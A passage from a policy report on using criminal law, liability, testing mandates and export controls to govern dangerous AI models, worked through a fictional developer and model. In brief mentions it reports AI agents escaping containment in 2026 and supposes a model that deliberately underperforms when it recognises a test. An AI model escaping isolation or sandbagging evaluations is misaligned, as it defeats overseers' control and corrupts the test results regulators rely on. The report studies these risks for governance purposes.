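- $455 million for its own compliance, safety and quality programmes

Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors said a jury might have acquitted the company (WTOP News, 2026, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*). The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, though he thought the deal failed to secure the necessary accountability. The appeals court let the dismissal stand in March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

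Prosecutors will probably find it easier to prove that a company lied about a capability than to prove the capability itself. But the Boeing case, which led to one acquittal and no conviction after more than five years of litigation, suggests that prosecutions for lying may still be slow and unsuccessful.

### Making polluters pay

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, usually called Superfund) deals with land that somebody has already poisoned. It makes four groups pay for the clean-up:

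- the current owner or operator of the site
- whoever owned or operated it when the dumping happened
- whoever arranged for the disposal
- whoever transported the waste and chose the site

Liability is strict, so having taken care is no defence, and it covers dumping that was legal at the time. If there is no reasonable way to divide the damage among the liable parties, the government can recover the full cost from any one of them. There are narrow exceptions, such as for buyers who properly investigated the land before buying it.

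The law limits who counts as a polluter. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), Shell had sold pesticide to a distributor and knew that some of it spilled during deliveries. The Supreme Court held that Shell had not "arranged" for disposal, because it had sold a useful product and did not intend the spills. An AI law with the same wording would probably not make Larkfield liable for selling Heron, even though Larkfield expected a few customers to misuse it.

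The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scores each site's danger from 0 to 100, based on factors such as toxicity and how many people live nearby. A site that scores 28.5 or more can join the national list for long-term clean-up. The EPA chose that number because it produced the list of at least 400 sites that Congress had asked for, and says it does not mark the point where a site becomes dangerous. Such an arbitrary cut-off is tolerable here because crossing it leads to a closer investigation, but it would be indefensible as the boundary of a crime.

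The EPA can order a responsible company to act if a site may present "an imminent and substantial endangerment". A company that refuses without good reason risks daily fines and having to pay up to three times what the government spends doing the work. General Electric argued that this left companies no real choice but to obey. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2010, reasoning that a company can refuse, wait for the EPA to sue, and then defend itself before a judge.

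Clean-ups of sites on the national list are slow even when everyone agrees they are needed. *Times to Complete the Assessment and Cleanup of Hazardous Waste Sites* (US General Accounting Office, 1997) found that sites listed in 1996 had been discovered an average of 9.4 years earlier. Clean-ups finished that year had taken an average of 10.6 years from listing, up from 3.9 years in the late 1980s. In early 2025 about 1,340 sites were still on the list, and the EPA had removed about 460 since the early 1980s. At many of the remaining sites, construction is finished but the groundwater will have to be pumped and treated for decades.

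### The crime of knowing endangerment

A separate law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA), governs hazardous waste before it creates a Superfund site. Each shipment travels with a document that names its producer, carrier and destination. Waste counts as hazardous if it is on a list or fails one of several laboratory tests. For example, a watery liquid with a pH of 2 or less counts as hazardous because it is corrosive.

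RCRA also lets the EPA act against an "imminent and substantial endangerment." In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court read that phrase as requiring a threat that exists now, even if its effects come later. The FRONTIER Act's "imminent catastrophic risk" would work similarly.

Knowingly storing or dumping hazardous waste without a permit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 15 years for knowing endangerment, which means handling waste illegally while knowing that this places another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The accused must actually have been aware of the danger, but prosecutors may prove this through circumstantial evidence, including steps the accused took to avoid learning the facts.

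Allan Elias owned a fertiliser business in Idaho. In 1996 he sent workers into a tank to clean out sludge that contained cyanide, without testing the air or giving them the safety equipment they asked for. One of them, aged 20, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage. A jury convicted Elias of knowing endangerment and other offences, and a judge sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

An equivalent crime for AI would apply to a manager who disabled Heron's isolation knowing that this put people in immediate danger, but not to one who discovered its dangerous capability and kept Heron contained. Prosecutors could rarely use it before an attack was under way, because "imminent danger" to another person is harder to show with a model that somebody might misuse next year than with a man in a tank.

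### Which conditions do AI models meet?

These regimes suggest that repair succeeds only if someone can trace the product, the regulator can test it, the harm builds slowly enough for people to stop it, and a remedy exists. How far Heron meets these conditions depends on where it runs.

| Condition | Used inside the laboratory | Offered as a service | Released as weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable | By Larkfield, but officials may not know it exists | Yes | The original, but not the copies |
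| Testable by a regulator | Only with Larkfield's cooperation or a legal power of access | Partly from outside, fully with access | Yes, by anyone |
| Slow harm | Not if an agent escapes | For some harms | For some harms, but nobody can halt the copies |
| Available remedy | Isolation or shutdown | Filters, retraining or withdrawal | None that reaches every copy |

Larkfield can easily remedy a danger in Heron before release by switching the model off, because no customers use it yet. It is harder for anyone outside the laboratory to learn that the model needs repair. GM hid a defect in cars that millions of people were driving, and journalists still found that the cars stalled. Journalists cannot try out an unreleased model, so a regulator would need inspectors inside the laboratory, or reports from staff who do not fear the consequences of speaking up.

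Larkfield could also isolate Heron without knowing why it behaves dangerously, as Boeing did with the 787's batteries. But unlike a battery, an AI system can look for a way out of its containment, and OpenAI's agents found one in July 2026. According to Sanders and Casar, the company took nearly two weeks to notice. A repair duty that starts with a report due within five working days would have been too slow to stop that attack.

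Repair duties fit a hosted service best because every user reaches the same model through Larkfield's computers. A new version can replace the old one everywhere in an hour, so the completion rate is 100%. The closest example among cars is a software recall. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars by sending them an update for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and few owners had to visit a garage. But in April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. Heron's repair would also need its own test, because fast delivery does not make a remedy effective.

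Whether a service can be repaired in time also depends on the kind of harm. If Heron helps with fraud or gives bad medical advice, complaints accumulate as they did with GM's switch, and Larkfield can respond after the first dozen. If Heron helps someone start an epidemic, the first failure may be the disaster itself. Larkfield would then have to make the repair before anyone is hurt, based on tests alone, and the history of recalls offers little guidance on how to do that.

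Once a model's weights are released, the regulator can test the model freely but has nobody to send a repair to. Even among recalled cars, whose manufacturers can write to owners and offer a free remedy, about four in ten remain unrepaired after more than a year.

Released weights are more like polluted groundwater than a faulty car, because nobody can collect them once they have spread. The law can still make whoever released them pay to protect the people they could harm. A statute modelled on Superfund could charge Larkfield for defences elsewhere, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, even if it had not been careless. A small developer might not have the money. Superfund has the same problem with bankrupt polluters, and partly addresses it with taxes on oil and chemical companies.

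## Does the threat of punishment make developers more careful, or less open?

The threat of punishment can do both. It gives developers a reason to take precautions that make punishment less likely, but also a reason not to test their models or report the results, because prosecutors could use the findings. Economists have modelled both effects, and American environmental policy provides some evidence on reporting.

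### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is money someone pays to do something permitted, such as a fee for each tonne of pollution. A sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A price usually rises gradually with the harm, so people weigh it against what they gain. A sanction applies abruptly once someone does what is forbidden, and it is usually more than large enough to deter most people. Moderate changes in its size therefore affect few people, while changing what is forbidden affects many.

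Cooter recommended sanctions when officials know what behaviour is best but cannot measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know what behaviour is best. Neither condition holds for a general model such as the fictional Heron, because officials can't say exactly how much capability is too much and can only guess at the harm until someone misuses the model.

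Uncertainty also makes the size of a sanction matter much more. Larkfield (Heron's developer) and the court can only estimate how capable Heron is, so the chance of punishment rises gradually as Heron approaches the legal limit instead of jumping when Heron crosses it.

### Why uncertainty can cause too much care or too little

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a company that doesn't know exactly where a court will draw the line. They let x stand for how risky the company's behaviour is, such as the risk that a railway's sparks will set fire to nearby fields. B(x) is the company's benefit and L(x) is the expected harm to others. The best level of risk for society, x*, is the one that maximises

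B(x) − L(x).

If the company pays for the harm only when a court finds that it broke the rule, it maximises

B(x) − F(x)L(x),

where F(x) is the probability that the court finds against it. This probability is less than 100%, so the company ignores part of the harm and has a reason to take too little care. But extra care also reduces the chance of having to pay anything, which is a reason to take too much. At x*, the company's net gain from taking slightly more risk is

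[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

L′ is the rate at which the expected harm rises with x, and F′ is the rate at which the chance of liability rises with x. The company takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

The two effects don't cancel out even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. In one simple case with such errors, Calfee and Craswell found that companies are most likely to take too little care when the best level of risk is close to zero. A legislature probably wants that level of risk for help with biological weapons.

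A traditional solution is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment, so an offender with a one-in-ten chance of being punished owes ten times the harm. Under this model, that penalty can be too severe because the company also tries to reduce its chance of punishment. Craswell (1999) likewise concluded in *Deterrence and Damages* that the formula often fails to produce the best penalty.

Clearer rules may still improve compliance. The article *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that companies tend to take more compliant positions when they are more certain about the law, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. If a ban is vague, a developer's lawyers might look for the most permissive reading they can defend.

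### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield can spend $0, $2 million, $5 million or $9 million on precautions such as removing dangerous papers from Heron's training data and checking the result. Spending more lowers both the chance of harm and the chance that a court will punish Larkfield. The cost to society is the cost of the precautions plus the chance of harm multiplied by its size.

| Spending on precautions | Chance of harm | Cost to society if the harm is 100 | Cost to society if the harm is 1,000 | Chance of punishment |
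|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 6 | 42 | 40% |
| 5 | 2% | 7 | 25 | 10% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 10.5 | 24 | 1% |

If the harm would be 100, Larkfield should spend 2. If it would be 1,000, Larkfield should spend 9. But Larkfield considers its own costs, which are the precautions plus the chance of punishment multiplied by the sanction:

| Spending on precautions | Sanction of 2 | Sanction of 5 | Sanction of 20 | Sanction of 200 |
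|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 18 | 180 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 10 | 82 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7 | 25 |
| 9 | 9.02 | 9.05 | 9.2 | 11 |
| Larkfield spends | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

When the harm is 100, a sanction of 5 gives the best result. A sanction of 2 is too weak, and one of 20 makes Larkfield spend more than it should. A sanction of 200 costs society 10.5 instead of 6, which is worse than having no precautions.

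When the harm is 1,000, a sanction of 200 gives the best result. A sanction of 20 costs society only 1 more, but a sanction of 2 costs 76 more because Larkfield takes no precautions. The objection that severe punishment makes developers too careful therefore becomes weaker as the possible harm grows. A legislature still has to judge how large that harm might be. If it thinks harms of 100 and 1,000 are equally likely, the best amount for Larkfield to spend on precautions is 5, and a sanction of 20 is enough to make it spend that much.

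### The option of not building Heron

Larkfield can also avoid punishment by abandoning Heron. Suppose Heron is worth 8 to Larkfield and nothing to anyone else. If the harm is 100, society gains 2 when Larkfield builds Heron with the right precautions. But with a sanction of 200, even the cheapest way to build Heron costs Larkfield 11, so it abandons a worthwhile project. If the harm is 1,000, Larkfield is right to abandon Heron, because building it would cost society at least 24.

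A sanction can also lead a developer to take the right precautions but be too small to stop a project that isn't worth the risk. Suppose Heron is worth 15 to Larkfield and the harm is 1,000. Under a sanction of 200, Larkfield spends 9 on precautions and has a 1% chance of being sanctioned, which adds 2 on average. Its total cost is 11, so it builds Heron. The cost to society is 24, because the expected harm adds 15 to the 9 spent on precautions. To make Larkfield's cost equal society's, the sanction would have to be 1,500, since a 1% chance of paying 1,500 costs 15 on average.

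Excessive deterrence is a more serious concern if many of a model's benefits go to people other than its developer. Suppose Heron is worth 8 to Larkfield and another 30 to patients and researchers. Society would gain 14 from building it even if the harm is 1,000, but a sanction of 200 would make Larkfield give up.

The example also assumes that every precaution reduces the chance of punishment. Under a ban on the capability itself, a filter on Heron's answers might reduce the chance of harm from 10% to 4% but leave the chance of punishment at 90%. Larkfield would then have no legal reason to install the filter, but it would have a reason to remove the capability, abandon Heron or hide what Heron can do. A repair duty that gives credit for the filter would reward Larkfield for installing it.

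### Why a company might not look

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) examines companies that are criminally liable for their employees' crimes. A company that monitors its staff can prevent some crimes, but its records also make it easier for prosecutors to prove the crimes it fails to prevent. If the second effect is larger, a more severe penalty can lead the company to monitor less.

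Testing can create the same problem for Larkfield. Suppose the sanction is 20. Without a thorough testing programme, a new model has a 10% chance of being illegal, and if it is, prosecutors have a 20% chance of proving it. The expected penalty is 10% × 20% × 20, or 0.4. With testing, Larkfield fixes some models before they become illegal, so the chance of illegality falls to 6%. But its test records raise the chance of proof to 60%, so the expected penalty rises to 0.72, even though its models are safer. Doubling the sanction to 40 would also double the extra expected penalty from testing, from 0.32 to 0.64.

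The law on wilful blindness is more useful against a manager who cancels a test than against one who gives the testers too little time or stops after one reassuring score.

Lawmakers can reduce the sanction for companies that test. If it fell from 20 to 10, Larkfield's expected penalty with testing would be 0.36, slightly less than without it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability for companies with schemes that reduce penalties for those that run compliance programmes or report wrongdoing. The reduction has to depend on the quality of the monitoring, or companies could earn it with a programme they don't put into practice.

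### When it pays to report

Once Larkfield has found a violation, it has to decide whether to report it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that someone who cares only about the average cost will report if

r ≤ p × s,

where r is the penalty after reporting, p is the chance of getting caught otherwise, and s is the penalty for those who get caught. If Larkfield has a 20% chance of getting caught and would then pay 20, it will report for any penalty up to 4. If the penalty after reporting is exactly 4, violations are no more attractive than before, but officials no longer have to investigate the companies that report.

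A much smaller penalty would also encourage reporting, but it would deter fewer violations. The car law's safe harbour limits this problem by excluding people who knew of the danger when they misreported.

The threat of prison can help a self-reporting system even if few people are imprisoned. Kaplow and Shavell show that threatening people who stay silent with prison makes it cheaper to persuade them to report. In their model, everyone who broke the rule reports, so nobody guilty goes to prison.

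Inaccurate tests cause more trouble. In the same model, if officials wrongly clear 20% of the violators they examine and wrongly blame 20% of innocent people, the threat loses 40% of its force, because obeying the law gives less protection. Also, if every guilty developer reports, the only people left to convict of hiding a violation are innocent developers whose test results were wrong. Prosecutors should therefore need evidence of deliberate concealment, not just a higher score on a later test.

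In practice, many violators don't report. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the reduction in the penalty may be too small, that people may underestimate their chance of punishment, and that some may not know they have broken the law. The last reason matters most for AI, because a developer that hasn't tested its model has nothing to report.

### What happened when the EPA rewarded disclosure

American companies raised the same objection about pollution in the 1990s. They feared that internal audits would produce evidence that regulators, courts and whistle-blowers could use against them. Several companies, including the brewer Coors in Colorado, reported emissions from practices they had thought harmless and received large fines.

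By August 2001, 25 states had responded by giving companies some right to keep environmental audits out of court, and 21 offered some form of immunity for violations that companies reported and corrected. The EPA criticised such laws as "secrecy and amnesty". Its own Audit Policy, which began in 1995, offered lower fines instead. After a 2000 revision, it waived the punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days, corrected it (usually within 60 days) and took steps to prevent a repeat. The company still had to pay back any money it had gained by breaking the law.

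The policy looked popular. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, examined what companies had disclosed in 137 cases, which contained about 3,400 violations, and compared them with the violations EPA had found through ordinary enforcement:

| Type of violation | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
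|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

In one batch of 600 disclosed violations, 511 concerned a telephone company that had not told the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. A missing report can be serious if firefighters need to know about a dangerous chemical, so Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines before any reduction. Those fines, too, suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

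This doesn't prove that companies were hiding their worst violations, because the policy excluded violations that had caused, or might cause, serious harm, so companies had less reason to report them. Copying this exclusion into an AI law would be a bigger mistake, because every dangerous capability might cause serious harm and so would be excluded. Companies might also report small violations to make regulators less suspicious.

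*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that, on average, facilities that committed to monitoring themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the evidence for both effects came from facilities that already had clean records. Those with worse records showed no similar improvement. Leniency may therefore help careful developers do better without reforming careless ones.

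Overall, research gives little reason to expect disclosure policies to work alone. Studies of the EPA's Audit Policy suggest that it does not improve compliance rates, according to a summary by the agency. Kirkland reports in *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations* that the agency's inspector general also found in 2022 that the EPA lacked adequate controls for screening electronic disclosures. An AI regulator would also need a way to pick out the important reports.

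### What the 2026 incident disclosures show

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' intrusions in 2026, no law made it a crime to have a model capable of them. The disclosures show that companies will sometimes report embarrassing and dangerous events when they don't face such a charge.

These cases don't show that the companies would have stayed silent under a ban. Hugging Face had its own server logs, so OpenAI could not rely on keeping the attack secret. Californian and EU law also already required incident reports, and quick disclosure may have helped the companies keep customers' trust.

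Nobody can tell what share of incidents the companies disclosed, because a count of public disclosures would leave out any that nobody noticed or that a company kept hidden.

The companies disclosed attacks that had already happened, while a capability ban would often depend on private test results. A ban might therefore deter companies less from disclosing an attack that outsiders can see than from stating that they "cannot rule out" that a model could help make a weapon. Such a statement could help prove recklessness, so a developer's lawyers would probably want to remove it.

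### What criminal law can do that fines cannot

A developer may treat a fine as a business cost. If Larkfield could earn $50 million by releasing Heron before completing the tests it had promised, it might do so and pay the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53.

Larger fines are ineffective if the company cannot pay them. The economist Steven Shavell called this *The Judgment Proof Problem* in 1986. A company with $30 million treats a fine of $200 million much like a fine of $30 million, because it cannot lose more than it has. In the worked example, it would spend $5 million on precautions instead of $9 million. A company worth $100 million would spend the right amount on precautions, but if the harm were $1 billion, its expected cost would be $10 million and society's would be $24 million. It might therefore develop a model that should not be built. Lawmakers can reduce this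 problem by requiring insurance, but no insurer could cover the worst outbreaks.

The threat of prison can deter people whose company has no money left to pay a fine. It can also deter a manager who would receive a bonus for releasing an AI system early while shareholders paid the fine. Kaplow and Shavell treat prison as a supplement for when fines have reached their limit, because imprisoning someone costs society more than collecting money.

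Personal liability can also make a company less open internally. A tester who fears prison may keep a bad result from her manager if she should have found it earlier. A head of research who personally approved the training run may have to choose between protecting the public and protecting herself. A law can reduce this conflict by protecting individuals who report promptly, as well as their employer.

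Criminal law also expresses moral condemnation. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen argues that criminal prosecution of companies is still necessary, although many economists think a civil fine deters a company as well as a criminal fine of the same size. Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) explain in *Deterring Corporate Crime* that the law can discourage misconduct by establishing that it is wrong, and that corporate liability is vital to this effect. They add that governments must reliably detect misconduct for either condemnation or formal penalties to deter it. Condemnation is much easier to justify when a developer hides a dangerous result than when a careful developer trusted a faulty test. Convicting careful developers for trusting faulty tests could also make people take later convictions less seriously.

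Some harms, such as deaths in an epidemic, also can't be repaired by any payment, so the law has to act before the model causes them. But this argument supports early inspections and repair orders as much as it supports prison. Criminal punishment adds most when a developer refuses to comply with those inspections or orders.

### Certainty and severity

In the simplest economic model, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance of getting caught matters more. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found stronger evidence that a higher chance of getting caught deters crime than that longer sentences do, particularly when sentences were already long.

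Executives may respond differently from burglars or robbers, but the evidence on companies doesn't clearly favour harsher punishment either. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues, found the most consistent evidence for combinations of measures, such as inspections together with penalties, and less support for punishment alone.

The 20-year maximum in the Sanders and Casar bill might therefore deter less than it appears to. A 1% chance of 20 years in prison averages out to about ten weeks, but an executive may ignore the 1% chance altogether. More inspections and better protection for whistle-blowers would raise the chance of punishment. A longer sentence could lower it if developers responded by running fewer tests, because much of the evidence that a model has a dangerous capability comes from the developers themselves.

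## What can be made a crime without measuring the capability?

A legislature can punish a developer for training a very large model without permission, refusing to submit it for testing, lying to a regulator, disobeying an order to stop, or exporting the model's weights without a licence. A court can decide any of these cases without determining what the model can do, but none of these offences covers every dangerous model. In the United States, lying to federal officials and breaking export controls are already crimes, while the other three depend mostly on bills that have not become law.

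### Training above a compute threshold

Engineers count training computation in arithmetic operations. For a typical language model, the total is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which are the pieces of text the model trains on. Suppose the fictional developer Larkfield gave its model Heron one trillion weights and trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The total is

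6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

An inspector can check this figure against the hardware. If Larkfield used 20,000 chips that each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run took about 174 days, and the electricity bills should be consistent with that. Because the calculation is so simple, Larkfield would have trouble claiming that it exceeded the threshold by accident.

Heron exceeds both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the threshold of 10²⁶ that American laws and bills use. Neither is a point at which models become dangerous.

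The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced by Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators, came close to a licensing system, but for releasing models instead of training them. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and hacking. The bill's text required a developer to run an official evaluation before release and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could take 90 days to review the model and could prohibit its release if the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Senator Hassan's office promised a presumption of approval in its announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

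The bill's prison sentence of up to 10 years applied only to someone who knowingly released a model after the office had prohibited it. A developer faced a fine of up to $1 million a day if it skipped the evaluation, and apparently also if it released a model before the office had ruled. Larkfield could have kept Heron in-house and used it for anything, because the bill defined "deploy" as giving access to people outside the company. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

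The FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives, does cover training. A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement of who owns it and whom to contact. The civil penalty would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is trivial for large developers, which must have spent at least $1 billion on AI to count as large.

A licensing offence would punish anyone who knowingly trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. It would apply to Larkfield even if Heron were harmless, which is defensible if the crime is avoiding the check. But it would miss many dangerous models.

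Training keeps getting more efficient. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, Larkfield could match Heron two years later with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the American threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and V3 was among the best open models when it came out in December 2024.

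Developers can also get around a computation threshold by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. This can transfer much of the larger model's skill for a fraction of the computation. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used to fine-tune the same model later, but it doesn't mention the computation used to train a separate model whose answers the developer copied.

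A count of training operations also leaves out any gain from letting a finished model reason for longer.

Officials could adjust the threshold as training improves, but under the FRONTIER Act they could only raise it. If smaller training runs keep producing more capable models, the threshold would need to fall. The 2024 bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to Congress at least every two years.

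Developers might also divide one large run between two companies. In banking, Congress made it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid reporting them, and an AI law could copy that offence.

### Refusing to submit a model for testing

In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the U.S. Senate. The bill would require anyone developing a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, to hand over the code, training data, weights and details of how they trained it. They could not release the system without complying.

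The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum and no prison term. The bill does not specify whether the fine is civil or criminal. "Shall be fined" is common wording in criminal statutes, so the standard of proof could be in dispute.

The offence would be easy to prove. If the department asked Larkfield for Heron's weights and Larkfield refused, their correspondence would provide most of the evidence. But the bill would only require Larkfield to take part. The department would write a report and recommend ways to contain the risks, but the bill would not stop Larkfield from releasing Heron after a terrible result. The bill is meant to collect evidence for a permanent system of oversight, which the department would have to propose to Congress within 360 days.

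It would also miss a model that performs badly on purpose when it recognises a test, because the developer would have cooperated fully. The bill was referred to a U.S. Senate committee the day it was introduced. No later step is recorded, and the bill lapses on 3 January 2027.

### Lying to a regulator

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the federal government, or hides a material fact from it by a "trick, scheme, or device". The maximum is normally five years in prison. The speaker doesn't have to be under oath, and a lie is material if it could have influenced an official's decision, even if it didn't. If Heron scored 46 on the biology test and Larkfield told the Commerce Department that it scored 20, prosecutors could show that the statement was false by comparing it with the test record.

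Staying silent is usually not enough for a conviction. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned the concealment convictions of an official who had not told ethics officers everything about a golf trip with a lobbyist, because he had no legal duty to volunteer the information. A law against lying therefore needs to be paired with one that requires reporting.

The FRONTIER Act would create such duties. Developers would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, a loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some cases of a model deceiving its developer. A worrying test score is not on that list, so Larkfield could wait to disclose Heron's score until its next quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, or until it released Heron. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Lori Trahan's revised version would expand incident reporting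 and require disclosures about AI systems that help build new models.

False statements of opinion are harder to prosecute than false numbers. "We do not believe that Heron gives novices substantial help" is a lie only if Larkfield believes that it does. Section 1001 also concerns federal matters, so it would not normally cover a lie told only to Californian officials. Nor does it apply to a developer that is honest about a dangerous model, or to one that never tested its model and so has no results to lie about.

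### Disobeying an order

Suppose the Commerce Department orders Larkfield not to release Heron until it passes another test, and Larkfield releases it anyway. Prosecutors have to prove that the order existed and that Larkfield's managers knew about it and deliberately disobeyed it. The margin of error in Heron's test results no longer affects the verdict, but it still affects whether officials should have issued the order, so Larkfield needs some way to contest the order.

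The FRONTIER Act provides a fairly quick hearing. Larkfield would have 10 days to ask for one on a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide. The Secretary would have to show Larkfield all the information behind the order. But the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would also run the hearing.

No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The court could not reconsider that order's validity in an enforcement action. Willfully violating either kind of order is punishable by up to 10 years in prison. If a provisional order expired without a final one, Larkfield's chief executive could apparently go to prison for defying an order that no court had reviewed.

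Two Supreme Court decisions suggest that Congress can decide which court hears a developer's challenge to an order, and set a deadline, but probably can't rule out a challenge altogether. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Court upheld the convictions of people who had sold beef above a wartime price limit. They could not challenge the limit at their trial, but they could have done so earlier in a special court. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), which concerned defendants charged with returning to the country after deportation, the Court held that when an official's decision is an essential part of a crime, there must be some meaningful review of it. The FRONTIER Act's final orders would very likely pass this test, but an unreviewed provisional order might not.

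An order can take effect before it is reviewed. In 2013 a British inspector decided that corrosion had made the stairways to an oil platform's helicopter deck unsafe, and served Chevron with a notice prohibiting their use. Chevron had the metal tested, and the test found it was strong enough. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a tribunal could take the later test into account and cancel the notice. The same approach would suit Heron. An order could stop its release on the available evidence and be lifted if better evidence clears the model.

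A sensible minimum would be immediate written reasons for the order, a hearing within days before someone who did not issue it, and a judge's review before anyone goes to prison. The 2024 bill fell short, offering only a second review by the same office and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary, each of which could take 90 days. It did not mention the courts, though a developer could probably have sued under general administrative law.

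### Exporting model weights

The United States has regulated model weights directly only through export control. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to send most countries the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That May, the department announced it would not enforce the rule, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) recounts. A regulation of 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the rule and also removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

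The new regulation concentrates on chips. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, it aims to stop foreign companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that sells more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. That amount can be calculated from the hardware without testing any model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, so a defendant might argue that the bureau lacked the authority to make this rule.

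No general licence requirement for weights remains, but officials can still impose one on a single company by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The department never published either letter in the Federal Register.

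Willfully breaking export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders and Casar bill. U.S. Senator Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), would apply these penalties to its restrictions on AI dealings with China.

Under a licence requirement like the rescinded one, a prosecutor could charge Larkfield with sending Heron's weights to a laboratory abroad without a licence. The offence would not cover sending them to a dangerous customer in Ohio. It might not cover publishing them either, because American export rules generally do not apply to published technology. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints.

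Requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a free speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building the constitutional protections for speech into any licensing system anyway. Those protections might resemble the ones in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court to enforce a refusal, and prove there that the film was not protected speech.

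### From persuasion to incapacitation

These offences work better as parts of one system than separately. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, describes how to combine penalties in an enforcement pyramid. The base is persuasion, where regulators do most of their work. The higher levels are, in order, warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and permanent loss of the licence. Regulators call the last level incapacitation because it leaves the company unable to repeat the offence.

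A regulator normally starts with persuasion, moves to tougher measures if the company resists, and eases off if it cooperates. Persuasion works partly because the company knows that tougher measures can follow. Starting with punishment would waste effort on companies that would have complied anyway, and might teach them to hide problems.

Ayres and Braithwaite placed suspension above criminal punishment in their pyramid, but for a dangerous model, suspension should not have to wait for punishment. Punishment should depend on what a person did, but a regulator may have to stop Heron because of how dangerous it might be, before anyone at Larkfield has done anything wrong.

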